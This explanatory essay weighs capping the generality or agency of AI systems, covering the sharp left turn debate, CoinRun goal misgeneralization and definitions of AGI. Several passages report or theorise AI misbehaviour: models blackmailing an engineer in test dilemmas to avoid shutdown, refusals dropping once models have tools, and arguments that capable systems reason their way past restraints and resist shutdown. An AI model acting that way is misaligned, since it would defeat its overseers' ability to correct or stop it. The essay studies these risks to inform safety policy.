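# Limiting how general and how agentic AI systems are, as a hedge against capabilities outrunning alignment

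## The worry about capabilities and alignment, and what a cap would remove

One proposed safety strategy is to cap the generality or agency of AI systems. Developers would deliberately build systems that can do fewer kinds of task, or take fewer actions of their own, than current techniques allow. Supporters offer such a cap as a hedge against AI systems becoming able to do more and more things while the training that keeps them well behaved falls behind.

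*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, and *alignment* is the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned, and a perfectly aligned system can be too weak to be useful.

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are both general and agentic. One model can draft contracts, debug software and answer medical questions, and with the right software around it, it can also operate a computer. The case for limiting both traits starts with how developers build these models, because a model's knowledge and its good behaviour come largely from different stages of development.

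### How developers make a modern model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay by a physicist who opposes building superhuman general AI, describes the usual procedure. A program scores the network's output on a task, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times.

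A language model is first trained to predict. During *pretraining*, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, often with images and sound as well, and scores it on how much probability it gives to whatever comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text in a plausible way. The training text includes proofs, recipes, computer programs and court judgments, and a network cannot predict all of these well without learning a good deal of mathematics, cookery, programming and law. Aguirre notes that the developers of GPT-4 neither predicted nor intended many of the abilities it acquired in this way.

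A base model makes a poor assistant, since it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore use *fine-tuning*, a smaller round of training on chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. They combine this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, mostly build ability. Rewards based on human judgments of the answers produce much of a model's restraint, such as its habit of declining to help with a poisoning. Finally, developers add *scaffolding*, ordinary software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in repeated steps.

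Much of what a model knows therefore predates any training in how to use it.

### What it means for a skill or a restraint to generalize

Training can cover only some of the situations a system will meet. A skill or habit *generalizes* when it carries over to the others. For example, someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback can usually drive a van. But a call-centre worker who learned never to read out a customer's address on the telephone may still paste it into an email, because the training mentioned only telephones. In that case, the worker's ability to find the address generalized to email, but the restraint about sharing it did not.

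The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way through the levels, but it went to the coin's old location and ignored the coin.

Language models have shown a failure much like the call-centre one. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models from five families on the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and in two versions that gave the model tools to act with. Models in all five families refused between 44 and 76 per cent of the chat requests, but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools.

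Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the problem in its own tests. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including its Claude 4 family, sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in safety training, the great majority of which was then chat without tool use. They suggest that where safety training is sparse, a model tends to fall back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about misbehaving machines.

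Their attempts to fix the failure are more informative than the failure itself. They first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaves well in dilemmas very like the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought it down to about 3 per cent. They then tried a small set of conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. This set worked as well as dilemma transcripts 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment of misbehaviour. Passing the test did not reliably predict good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the company's later models.

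Alignment can spread beyond the subjects used to train it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment with two models trained identically except for 5 per cent of the computation, which for one model went to health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on coding tasks. A version trained with conversations from many fields beat its baseline on 44 of 53 tests and did significantly worse on three. Bad behaviour also spreads. Earlier researchers, whom Jagadeesh and colleagues cite, trained models to write insecure code and found that they gave harmful advice and deceived people on unrelated subjects.

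These results are evidence that good behaviour can generalise to new situations. But they come from models whose conduct the testers could still check, in tests the testers had thought to write. The worry is about systems whose conduct testers could not check, in situations they had not thought to test.

### The worry, and how a cap would answer it

The worry is that an AI system's abilities may spread further than its good behaviour. A system that becomes general enough could grow competent in fields it was never trained in, such as biotechnology or computer security, while its restraints hold only in situations that resemble its training. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects this to happen by default and named it the sharp left turn. Tests beforehand would give little warning, because they would cover only the familiar situations. The feared outcome is loss of control,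 which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

Most alignment research tries to make AI systems behave well in every situation where they are capable. A cap does not solve that problem, but it reduces the range of situations in which a system has to behave well. A system that can only predict protein shapes will meet few situations in which an untested goal matters. A system that only answers questions has, on the face of it, no way to act on a bad goal if it has one.

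The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this *avoiding* the alignment problem, by which he means not building superintelligent agents at all. *Solving* it would mean building them, keeping control, and getting their main benefits safely. He counts avoidance as a victory if people obtain the main benefits some other way, and as a "costly non-failure" if they stay safe but go without those benefits. Much of the argument over caps is about which of these outcomes they would produce.

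### Generality, agency and autonomy

A cap could limit a system's generality, agency or autonomy, which people easily confuse. *Generality* is the range of different tasks that a system can do or quickly learn. *Agency* is the degree to which a system chooses actions to bring about outcomes. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a human approving each step. A system can have a lot of either agency or autonomy without having much of the other. A thermostat runs for years without anyone's approval but chooses almost nothing. A system that devises a twenty-step business plan and waits for approval before each step makes many choices but has very little autonomy.

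All three come in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Their generality scale runs from mastery of one task (1) to the whole range of human cognitive work (5). Their autonomy scale, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, ends at a system that performs every task without oversight. The other two scales are *goal complexity*, which rises with a system's ability to break an aim into subgoals and balance them, and *efficacy*, which is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. They treat all four as parts of agency. For judging caps, it is better to separate generality from agency and to judge agency mainly by goal complexity and efficacy. Their four worked examples then fall into a two-by-two table.

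| | Less agency | More agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Go program (AlphaGo): generality 1, goal complexity 2, efficacy 1, autonomy 3 | Self-driving car (Waymo): generality 2, goal complexity 4, efficacy 4, autonomy 4 |
| **General** | Question-answering language model (ChatGPT-3.5): generality 3, goal complexity 3, efficacy 2, autonomy 2 | General agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools): generality 3, goal complexity 4, efficacy 3, autonomy 3 |

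Every cell of the table contains an example, so a system can have either property without the other. The car makes consequential decisions in traffic but cannot write a letter, while the chat model can write the letter but cannot send it. Autonomy does not vary consistently with the rows or columns, since the Go program and the general agent get the same score.

The Go program's placement is debatable. It plans extremely well within a game, and it is on the left only because it has one goal and can't affect anything except the board. The language models in the table are also old, and the agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

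Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and scaffolding. A developer can move a model from the lower left cell to the lower right one largely by writing ordinary software around it, whereas turning AlphaGo into a chat model would mean starting again.

None of the scales measures how good a system is at what it does. AlphaGo scores low on almost every scale but plays Go better than any person. Aguirre treats competence as a separate dimension and would bar only systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Most proposals for a cap likewise leave skill within a permitted area unlimited.

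The proposals differ in which part of the table they give up:

- **Narrow superhuman systems.** Developers would train separate systems for single tasks or small families of tasks, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes, and let each one far surpass human experts there.
- **General tools and oracles.** A broad system would answer questions, or work out and display options, and a person would take every action.
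- **General predictors without goals.** A broad system would only estimate what is likely to be true or to happen, with no aims of its own for the estimates to serve, as in Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the organisation LawZero.

### The case for a cap in five premises

The argument for each of these proposals rests on five claims, and refuting any one of them would seriously weaken it.

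1. **The danger comes from general reasoning or from agency.** If it came from sheer skill in one hazardous field, such as designing viruses, a narrow system would carry it too. The "or" also hides a disagreement. Someone who blames general reasoning will take little comfort from an oracle that reasons about everything, and someone who blames agency will not be reassured by a narrow system that acts on its own.

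2. **Systems without the dangerous property can still be very useful.** *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, maintains that people "may lose surprisingly little", because biologists and chemists with powerful tools could do much of what enthusiasts expect from general AI. The chapter concedes that cures would take longer. Carlsmith also expects that the alternatives might be slower or more expensive, and he cares most about a benefit that is easy to overlook, namely safe and superintelligent help with making the next generation of AI safe.

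3. **They stay without it.** There is an awkward precedent here. Developers trained language models on one task, predicting text, and got general systems. They then added scaffolding to chat models and got agents. A cap that further training or some extra code can undo offers little protection.

4. **The cap does not remove something that alignment needs.** A system that knows little about people may also be unable to tell what they would object to. The Anthropic experiments give this some force. The training that spread best taught reasons, through conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas, and it is hard to see how anyone could give that training to a system that understands only proteins.

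5. **Developers and states would keep to it.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation of a lasting advantage for early adopters among the forces that shape where companies deploy AI. A developer that observes a cap while its rivals ignore it loses customers, and the rivals' systems stay as dangerous as before.

A stricter cap makes the third premise more likely to hold but the second and fifth less likely. A program that plays only Go is very unlikely to turn into anything else, but because it is so narrow, no company would accept it in place of a general assistant. A hedge can be worth having even if the premises don't hold completely, as long as it removes enough risk to justify its drawbacks. But its supporters do need a particular cap, strict enough to matter and loose enough that people would adopt it, for which all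 five premises hold reasonably well at once.

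## Whether the sharp left turn argument applies only to general reasoners

Every cap on generality or agency rests on the premise that the danger comes from general reasoning or from agency. The best-known argument for that premise is Soares's 2022 argument for a sharp left turn. Keeping systems narrow helps little if his argument applies to every trained system, but helps more if it applies only to systems that can reason about almost anything. Some of its steps, but not all, hold even for a program that plays a single video game.

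### Soares's argument step by step

Soares expects abilities to spread so far, into physics, bioengineering and psychology, that one system could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Nobody trains the system for these feats. Evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering either, he points out, and people still reached the Moon. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
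2. Those lessons share a simple structure, so a system that learns enough of them tends to fall into general competence. Soares calls this an attractor well.
3. What the system aims at is a free parameter. Nothing similar pulls its aims towards ours.
4. A system that reasons well will find reasons to get around its restraints, because they obstruct nearly any aim it might have.

Soares compares the lessons shared across tasks to arithmetic. Someone who has counted apples, coins and votes has used the same laws of addition each time, and can go on to add up things they have never counted before. General competence is an attractor, meaning a state that a process ends up in from many starting points, because good reasoning helps in every task. Aims are different, because the same reasoning can serve many aims, and improving it doesn't determine which one a system has.

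He gives the example of a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff use many games to train a system to pursue goals they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the landscape intact in Minecraft. They also train it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. All of this works until the system becomes generally competent. The training against wishful thinking then carries over, because accurate beliefs help with any aim, but the training to accept removal fails, because a system with almost any aim will achieve more of it by staying switched on, and the system can now work that out.

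Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the same asymmetry slightly earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A wrong belief about the world leads a system to make wrong predictions, which lower its score, so training corrects the belief. A wrong aim that produces the right behaviour in every training case doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't correct it. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back" only at the wrong belief. He adds that capable thinking has a fairly simple core and alignment does not. He compares getting a strong reasoner to accept shutdown to getting a system that has grasped arithmetic to answer 555 whenever someone asks for 222 + 222. Training might work on familiar sums but would probably fail on new ones.

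Both men argue from human evolution. Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough where they lived. It did not give them a desire for fitness itself, a concept nobody had until recently. Once people could reason about almost anything, they invented contraception, which let them enjoy sex without having children. Yudkowsky stresses that this happened late and fast, and that many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness stopped holding at about the same time.

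Present-day AI models offer little evidence either way, according to Soares. He isn't reassured that models answer moral questions well, because knowing the answer differs from caring about it. He would presumably say the same of OpenAI's finding that training on health conversations made a model more honest elsewhere. He concedes that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late. He could still be right, but his case rests on the reasoning itself and one historical example.

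### Which steps hold only for a general reasoner

The four steps differ in what they assume about the system.

| Step | What it assumes | Does it hold for a narrow system? |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks teach the same lessons | Varied training | Hardly, since the system meets only one kind of task |
| The system falls into general competence | Enough shared lessons to carry it into new fields | No, unless a single task can teach general reasoning |
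| Nothing pulls its aim towards ours | An intended goal and a simpler stand-in that training cannot tell apart | Yes |
| It finds reasons to evade its restraints | An aim that lasts, and some grasp of itself and of the people restraining it | Only if the system has that grasp |

Soares's own wording points to breadth. In a footnote he explains that he means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and not necessarily an AI system that rewrites and improves itself. Humans outstrip other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains. So a limit on generality might prevent the turn he describes, but a ban on self-improving AI would not. The phrase is little help in setting such a limit, though, because it doesn't specify how much generality is dangerous. Soares hopes to recognise the important thresholds when he sees them,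 but a cap would have to be set before a system reached them.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into separate, narrow services, each of which helps with a fragment of a hard problem and none of which has goals about the future. In a follow-up post, Soares replies that either these services all lack the core of intelligence and don't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

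The first half of the dilemma is only that narrow systems are too weak. Soares expects somebody else's undivided system to "start snowballing" and end the world before people with narrow services can prevent it. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether everyone would keep to a cap and whether capped systems could do enough, and it gives no reason to fear the narrow systems themselves. The second half depends on whether a system built for one job can become general without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky thinks some spillover is unavoidable, since nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. But that doesn't show that skills would spread to something as different as bioengineering, and how far they spread from a narrow task is an empirical question.

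### CoinRun: a wrong goal in a narrow system

The free-parameter step does hold for narrow systems. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels the researchers placed it at random. The agent handled the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

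A replication shows more clearly how completely the goal failed to carry over. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* for the same number of steps as the original and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that always moved right, choosing at random whether to run, jump or head downwards, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent therefore ran into most of its coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the 3.63-point gap came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

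Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out what goal the agent had learned instead of reaching the coin. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to standing at the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. Two parts of one small system had therefore learned different goals, both of them wrong.

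In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent treated keys as something like a goal in themselves, going out of its way to collect every one before opening the last chest, although half were useless to it.

A system can score badly because it pursues the wrong goal or because it is incompetent. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through a new environment. The probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have, is p_agt(τ). Its probability if the system maps what it observes to moves without any goal is p_dev(τ). *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the system scores low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a test on constructed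 paths in a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments, so nobody can simply run it on a language model.

Langosco and colleagues consider the conditions for this failure quite weak. Training must be varied enough to teach a robust skill, and some proxy must match the intended goal during training but differ from it later. Almost any practical task meets both conditions, so making a system narrow does not guarantee that it has the goal its developers intended.

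Narrowness does make the fault easier to repair. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used no new rewards. Their company's method let the agent explore 50 new levels and proposed two candidate goals, which a person can choose between by looking at two pictures. After further training on the right goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

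They present this as a step towards solving alignment in general. But all three repairs needed someone who knew which situations to vary or could recognise the right goal in a picture. A person can do that for a game with one coin, but it is much harder for a system that both drafts contracts and runs a laboratory. Repairs can be difficult even in simple games. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

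### Without a model of people or of itself

The CoinRun agent sees the pixels of a game. Nothing in those pixels corresponds to a researcher, an off switch or a training run, so the agent cannot plan to avoid being switched off or pretend to want the coin while somebody is watching. Its wrong goal was obvious as soon as somebody moved the coin. Soares's last step, in which the system reasons its way past its restraints, cannot happen with this agent. Langosco and colleagues say that they have not shown *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

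Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment given unlimited attempts. The main danger, in his view, is that a sufficiently powerful system will allow only one. Narrow systems mostly allow more, because their developers can watch them fail, change the training and try again.

Narrow systems can still fail in harmful ways. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a skilled agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one because it uses its skill to reach bad states. A program that controls a chemical plant could efficiently pursue the wrong target without any concept of a human being. The harm would depend on what its controls reach, so even narrow systems would need a limit on efficacy. But without a model of people, the program could not hide the fault or resist repair.

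### Three ingredients of open-ended learning

Soares doubts that most of a dangerous system's abilities will come from training. He notes that much of what people can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. Steven Byrnes develops this point in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and separates generality from learning more clearly than Soares does.

Byrnes asks how people can get better at something without new information. He suggests that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. In his account, such progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier successes without end. This happens with genes in evolution and with theories in science.

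Selection is the difficult part for a machine. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could always tell who had won because its programmers had built in the rules. A proof assistant such as Lean similarly checks whether a formal mathematical proof is correct. With a perfect checker, a narrow system can keep improving within its domain, up to perfect play. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero overtook everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing itself. When Byrnes wrote, AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, but it has since proved several. From his account, one would expect early success in mathematics because proofs can be checked perfectly.

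Law, military strategy, moral philosophy and running a business have no such checker. In these fields, people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas hang together, which improves with use. An AI system with discernment could use all three ingredients in any field. Byrnes calls the arrival of that ability the "sharp left turn" and expects it to take perhaps a couple of years rather than happen overnight. In early 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not have it to any significant degree, partly because a model could not revise its permanent store of knowledge when it noticed a mistake. Scaffolding that lets a model keep notes makes it harder to say whether the model has the ability.

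Byrnes's account explains why people don't worry about AlphaZero improving without limit. Learning becomes dangerous when it gives the learner new options that put it in situations its training never covered, which he calls a self-generated distribution shift. Humans, for example, used chemistry and engineering to make ice cream and video games, which their drives had not evolved to handle. AlphaZero can discover an opening that no human has played, but its discoveries don't take it outside the game it trains on.

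AlphaZero is safe because it acts only within a game, and a reliable checker alone would not make it safe. A system that searches for security holes in software also gets clear feedback on every attempt, but each success gives it something it can do outside the exercise. So a rule that exempted every narrow system with a reliable checker would exempt some of the systems that need the most care.

### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

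In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the historical example altogether. He argues that in most animals, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only genes pass on, and they change slowly. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive.

A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. According to Pope, human abilities rose sharply because almost all of this learning had been lost until culture began to preserve some of it.

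AI developers don't waste learning in this way. To reproduce the human case, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process whose objective leaves out what people want, give it roughly a billion times as much optimization as the process that shapes it, and let it run unsupervised. No sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities. He also denies that humans left their training environment when they left the savannah. Each person learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained in one place and used in another.

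Pope accepts that AI might still advance quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He thinks the second route is riskier, since data shapes a model's values more than its architecture does, but he considers the risk manageable. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working through such advances. He argues that humans became broadly capable because each generation widened what the next could learn from, so he sees no reason to expect AI to become broadly capable suddenly unless its training data widens to match. If he is right, a developer who wants to cap a system's generality has a good chance of doing so by keeping its training data narrow.

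Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that a historical case can still be evidence after someone has explained it, and that people would otherwise have to discard most arguments from past cases. This is a fair objection to Pope's strongest claim, that evolution should not be used in AI forecasts even as an illustration. It does less to support the analogy, because a case that depended on an unusual bottleneck is still weak evidence about a process without one.

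Byrnes's reply is better because he gives up the part of the argument that Pope attacks. He agrees that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thinks Pope explains only how humans pass on ideas, and leaves out how they choose among them and build on the good ones. On this account, language models already absorb large numbers of human ideas, and the jump in capabilities would come when they could also judge ideas and build on the good ones without help. Pope treats fresh data as the bottleneck, whereas Byrnes, a neuroscience researcher, says the useful data is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

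He replaces evolution with a story about a designer called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago, giving them a learning brain and sensible drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, finds they behave as she hoped, and goes away. When she returns, she finds contraceptives, appetite-suppressing drugs and people exploring imaginary landscapes from the sofa. Their brains are still much the same, and the surprises come from knowledge they built up themselves.

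This answers Pope's objection about wasted learning, since Ev designed the learners directly, much as programmers would. But the story only shows that Ev would be surprised. Byrnes admits that she could be pleased or appalled, depending on what she wanted. She also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers could monitor theirs. Byrnes calls this an important difference but doubts that it will last, because he expects people to build systems that run the whole loop without human involvement. An AI chief executive, for example, would be useless unless it could keep working out things that nobody had predicted.

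### Which cap the argument supports

Soares's argument, as he states it, supports limiting how general AI systems are, because his scenario requires varied training and competence that spreads into new fields. Narrow systems could still have the wrong goals, but people could find and correct their faults. The limit has to be tight, however, because Soares gives no way to tell in advance how much generality is too much.

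Byrnes's account holds up better after Pope's criticism, and it implies a cap on autonomous learning. Developers could permit a broad system as long as it did not generate ideas, judge them and build on the results in an open domain, all on its own. People would decide what it kept. AlphaZero could go on improving, since it learns in a closed world. This cap would give up less than strict narrowness does, but the loss would still be serious, because Byrnes doubts that AI could speed up alignment research tenfold without running that whole process itself.

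The case for capping goal pursuit is more contested. Carlsmith accepts much of the pessimists' picture, including the claim that a slightly wrong long-term goal would ruin the world if a powerful enough system pursued it. He concludes that developers should mostly avoid giving systems long-term goals and instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. He thinks this leaves more room for error than trying to get a long-term goal exactly right. A system without a lasting aim would have much less reason to evade its restraints. But Carlsmith admits that a system with even some long-term aims might find a harmful route that doesn't quite fall under the kinds of action it rejects.

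Soares doubts that developers can remove an AI system's goals and keep it useful. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky described their disagreement over a language model trained to imitate a human alignment researcher and do original work. Soares argued that once the model got beyond anything in its training, it could no longer copy familiar steps. It would either wander aimlessly or use the habits that help people in that situation, such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and asking what they are really trying to achieve. Those habits help with almost any goal, and the last of them can change the goal. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this difficulty. Karnofsky thought the outcome possible but much less likely, at least under some training methods.

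If Soares is right, a cap on goal pursuit fails once the system can do original research, and developers can then cap only its breadth or its autonomous learning. If Karnofsky is right, a general system could do valuable research without pursuing dangerous aims of its own, and developers would have much less reason to give up generality.

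## What counts as general and what counts as narrow

If the danger comes from general competence, anyone setting a cap on it needs a way to tell how general a system is. Definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people can do, are only a starting point, because researchers wrote them to recognise when the field had reached its goal. Anyone setting a cap has to identify systems that are still well short of that goal.

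### Four definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game. Their formula adds up the agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

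Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1/1,024 the weight of one that takes 10.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

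Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on the universal intelligence measure because it succeeds in only one environment, which is the result a supporter of a cap would want. But nobody can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward. The weights would also cause trouble, because environments with a higher K count for less. Describing a working biology laboratory would take a very long program, so a system's skill there would hardly affect its score.

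Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to measure skill alone, since developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, the score is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and he averages this over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value. *Priors* are the relevant information a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it gets from practice. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed half as much information scores twice as high.

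*Generalization difficulty*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much someone would have to add to the simplest program that did perfectly in training to get one that does well in the test. For CoinRun it was above zero, because a program that got past the obstacles and kept going right would do perfectly in training but miss coins in the test. A program that already contains the best move for every position in noughts and crosses scores zero, even though it plays perfectly.

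Chollet also distinguishes a learning system from the programs it produces. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero training procedure learned chess, shogi and Go, but each of the resulting networks plays only one game. A company could sell three narrow networks and keep a much more general learner to itself, so a cap that applied only to finished products would not cover the learner.

Chollet's definition depends on the choice of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles that applies his definition, may measure aptitude for such puzzles instead of general intelligence.

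Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, rate systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

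Morris and colleagues classify systems that do "a set of tasks" as narrow, and their examples range from the chess program Stockfish to Apple's assistant Siri and image generators that can draw almost anything a user describes. They leave open which tasks count and what share of them a general system must master, although they expect the share to be very high. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed their own five levels partly because they objected to having only two categories, narrow and general.

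*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete definition: an AI system that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Its score gives equal weight to ten abilities identified through a century of psychological testing, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly lists human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

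Hendrycks and colleagues score systems mainly on breadth, so outstanding skill in one subject adds very little. A system that is proficient in exactly one of physics, chemistry and biology gets one percentage point, and further skill in that subject adds nothing. A program that could only design viruses, but did so better than any scientist, would score close to zero.

A regulator also cannot treat every system that falls short of AGI as narrow, because GPT-5 fell well short by this definition and few people would call it narrow.

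### The dispute over whether people are general

Some researchers think nothing is general, including people. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, one of his examples was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

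Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an all-purpose computer, and that such a machine could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

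LeCun and three co-authors then made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They suggest that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

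They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two optimization methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. The theorem is weaker support than it looks because, as Chollet had already pointed out, it gives every possible problem equal weight, and the problems that arise in our universe are far from an even sample.

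Chollet has better evidence for the same view of people. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much less good in three, and practically unable to do it in four.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do or quickly learn an enormous range of things. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "general" should mean broad by human standards or capable of anything.

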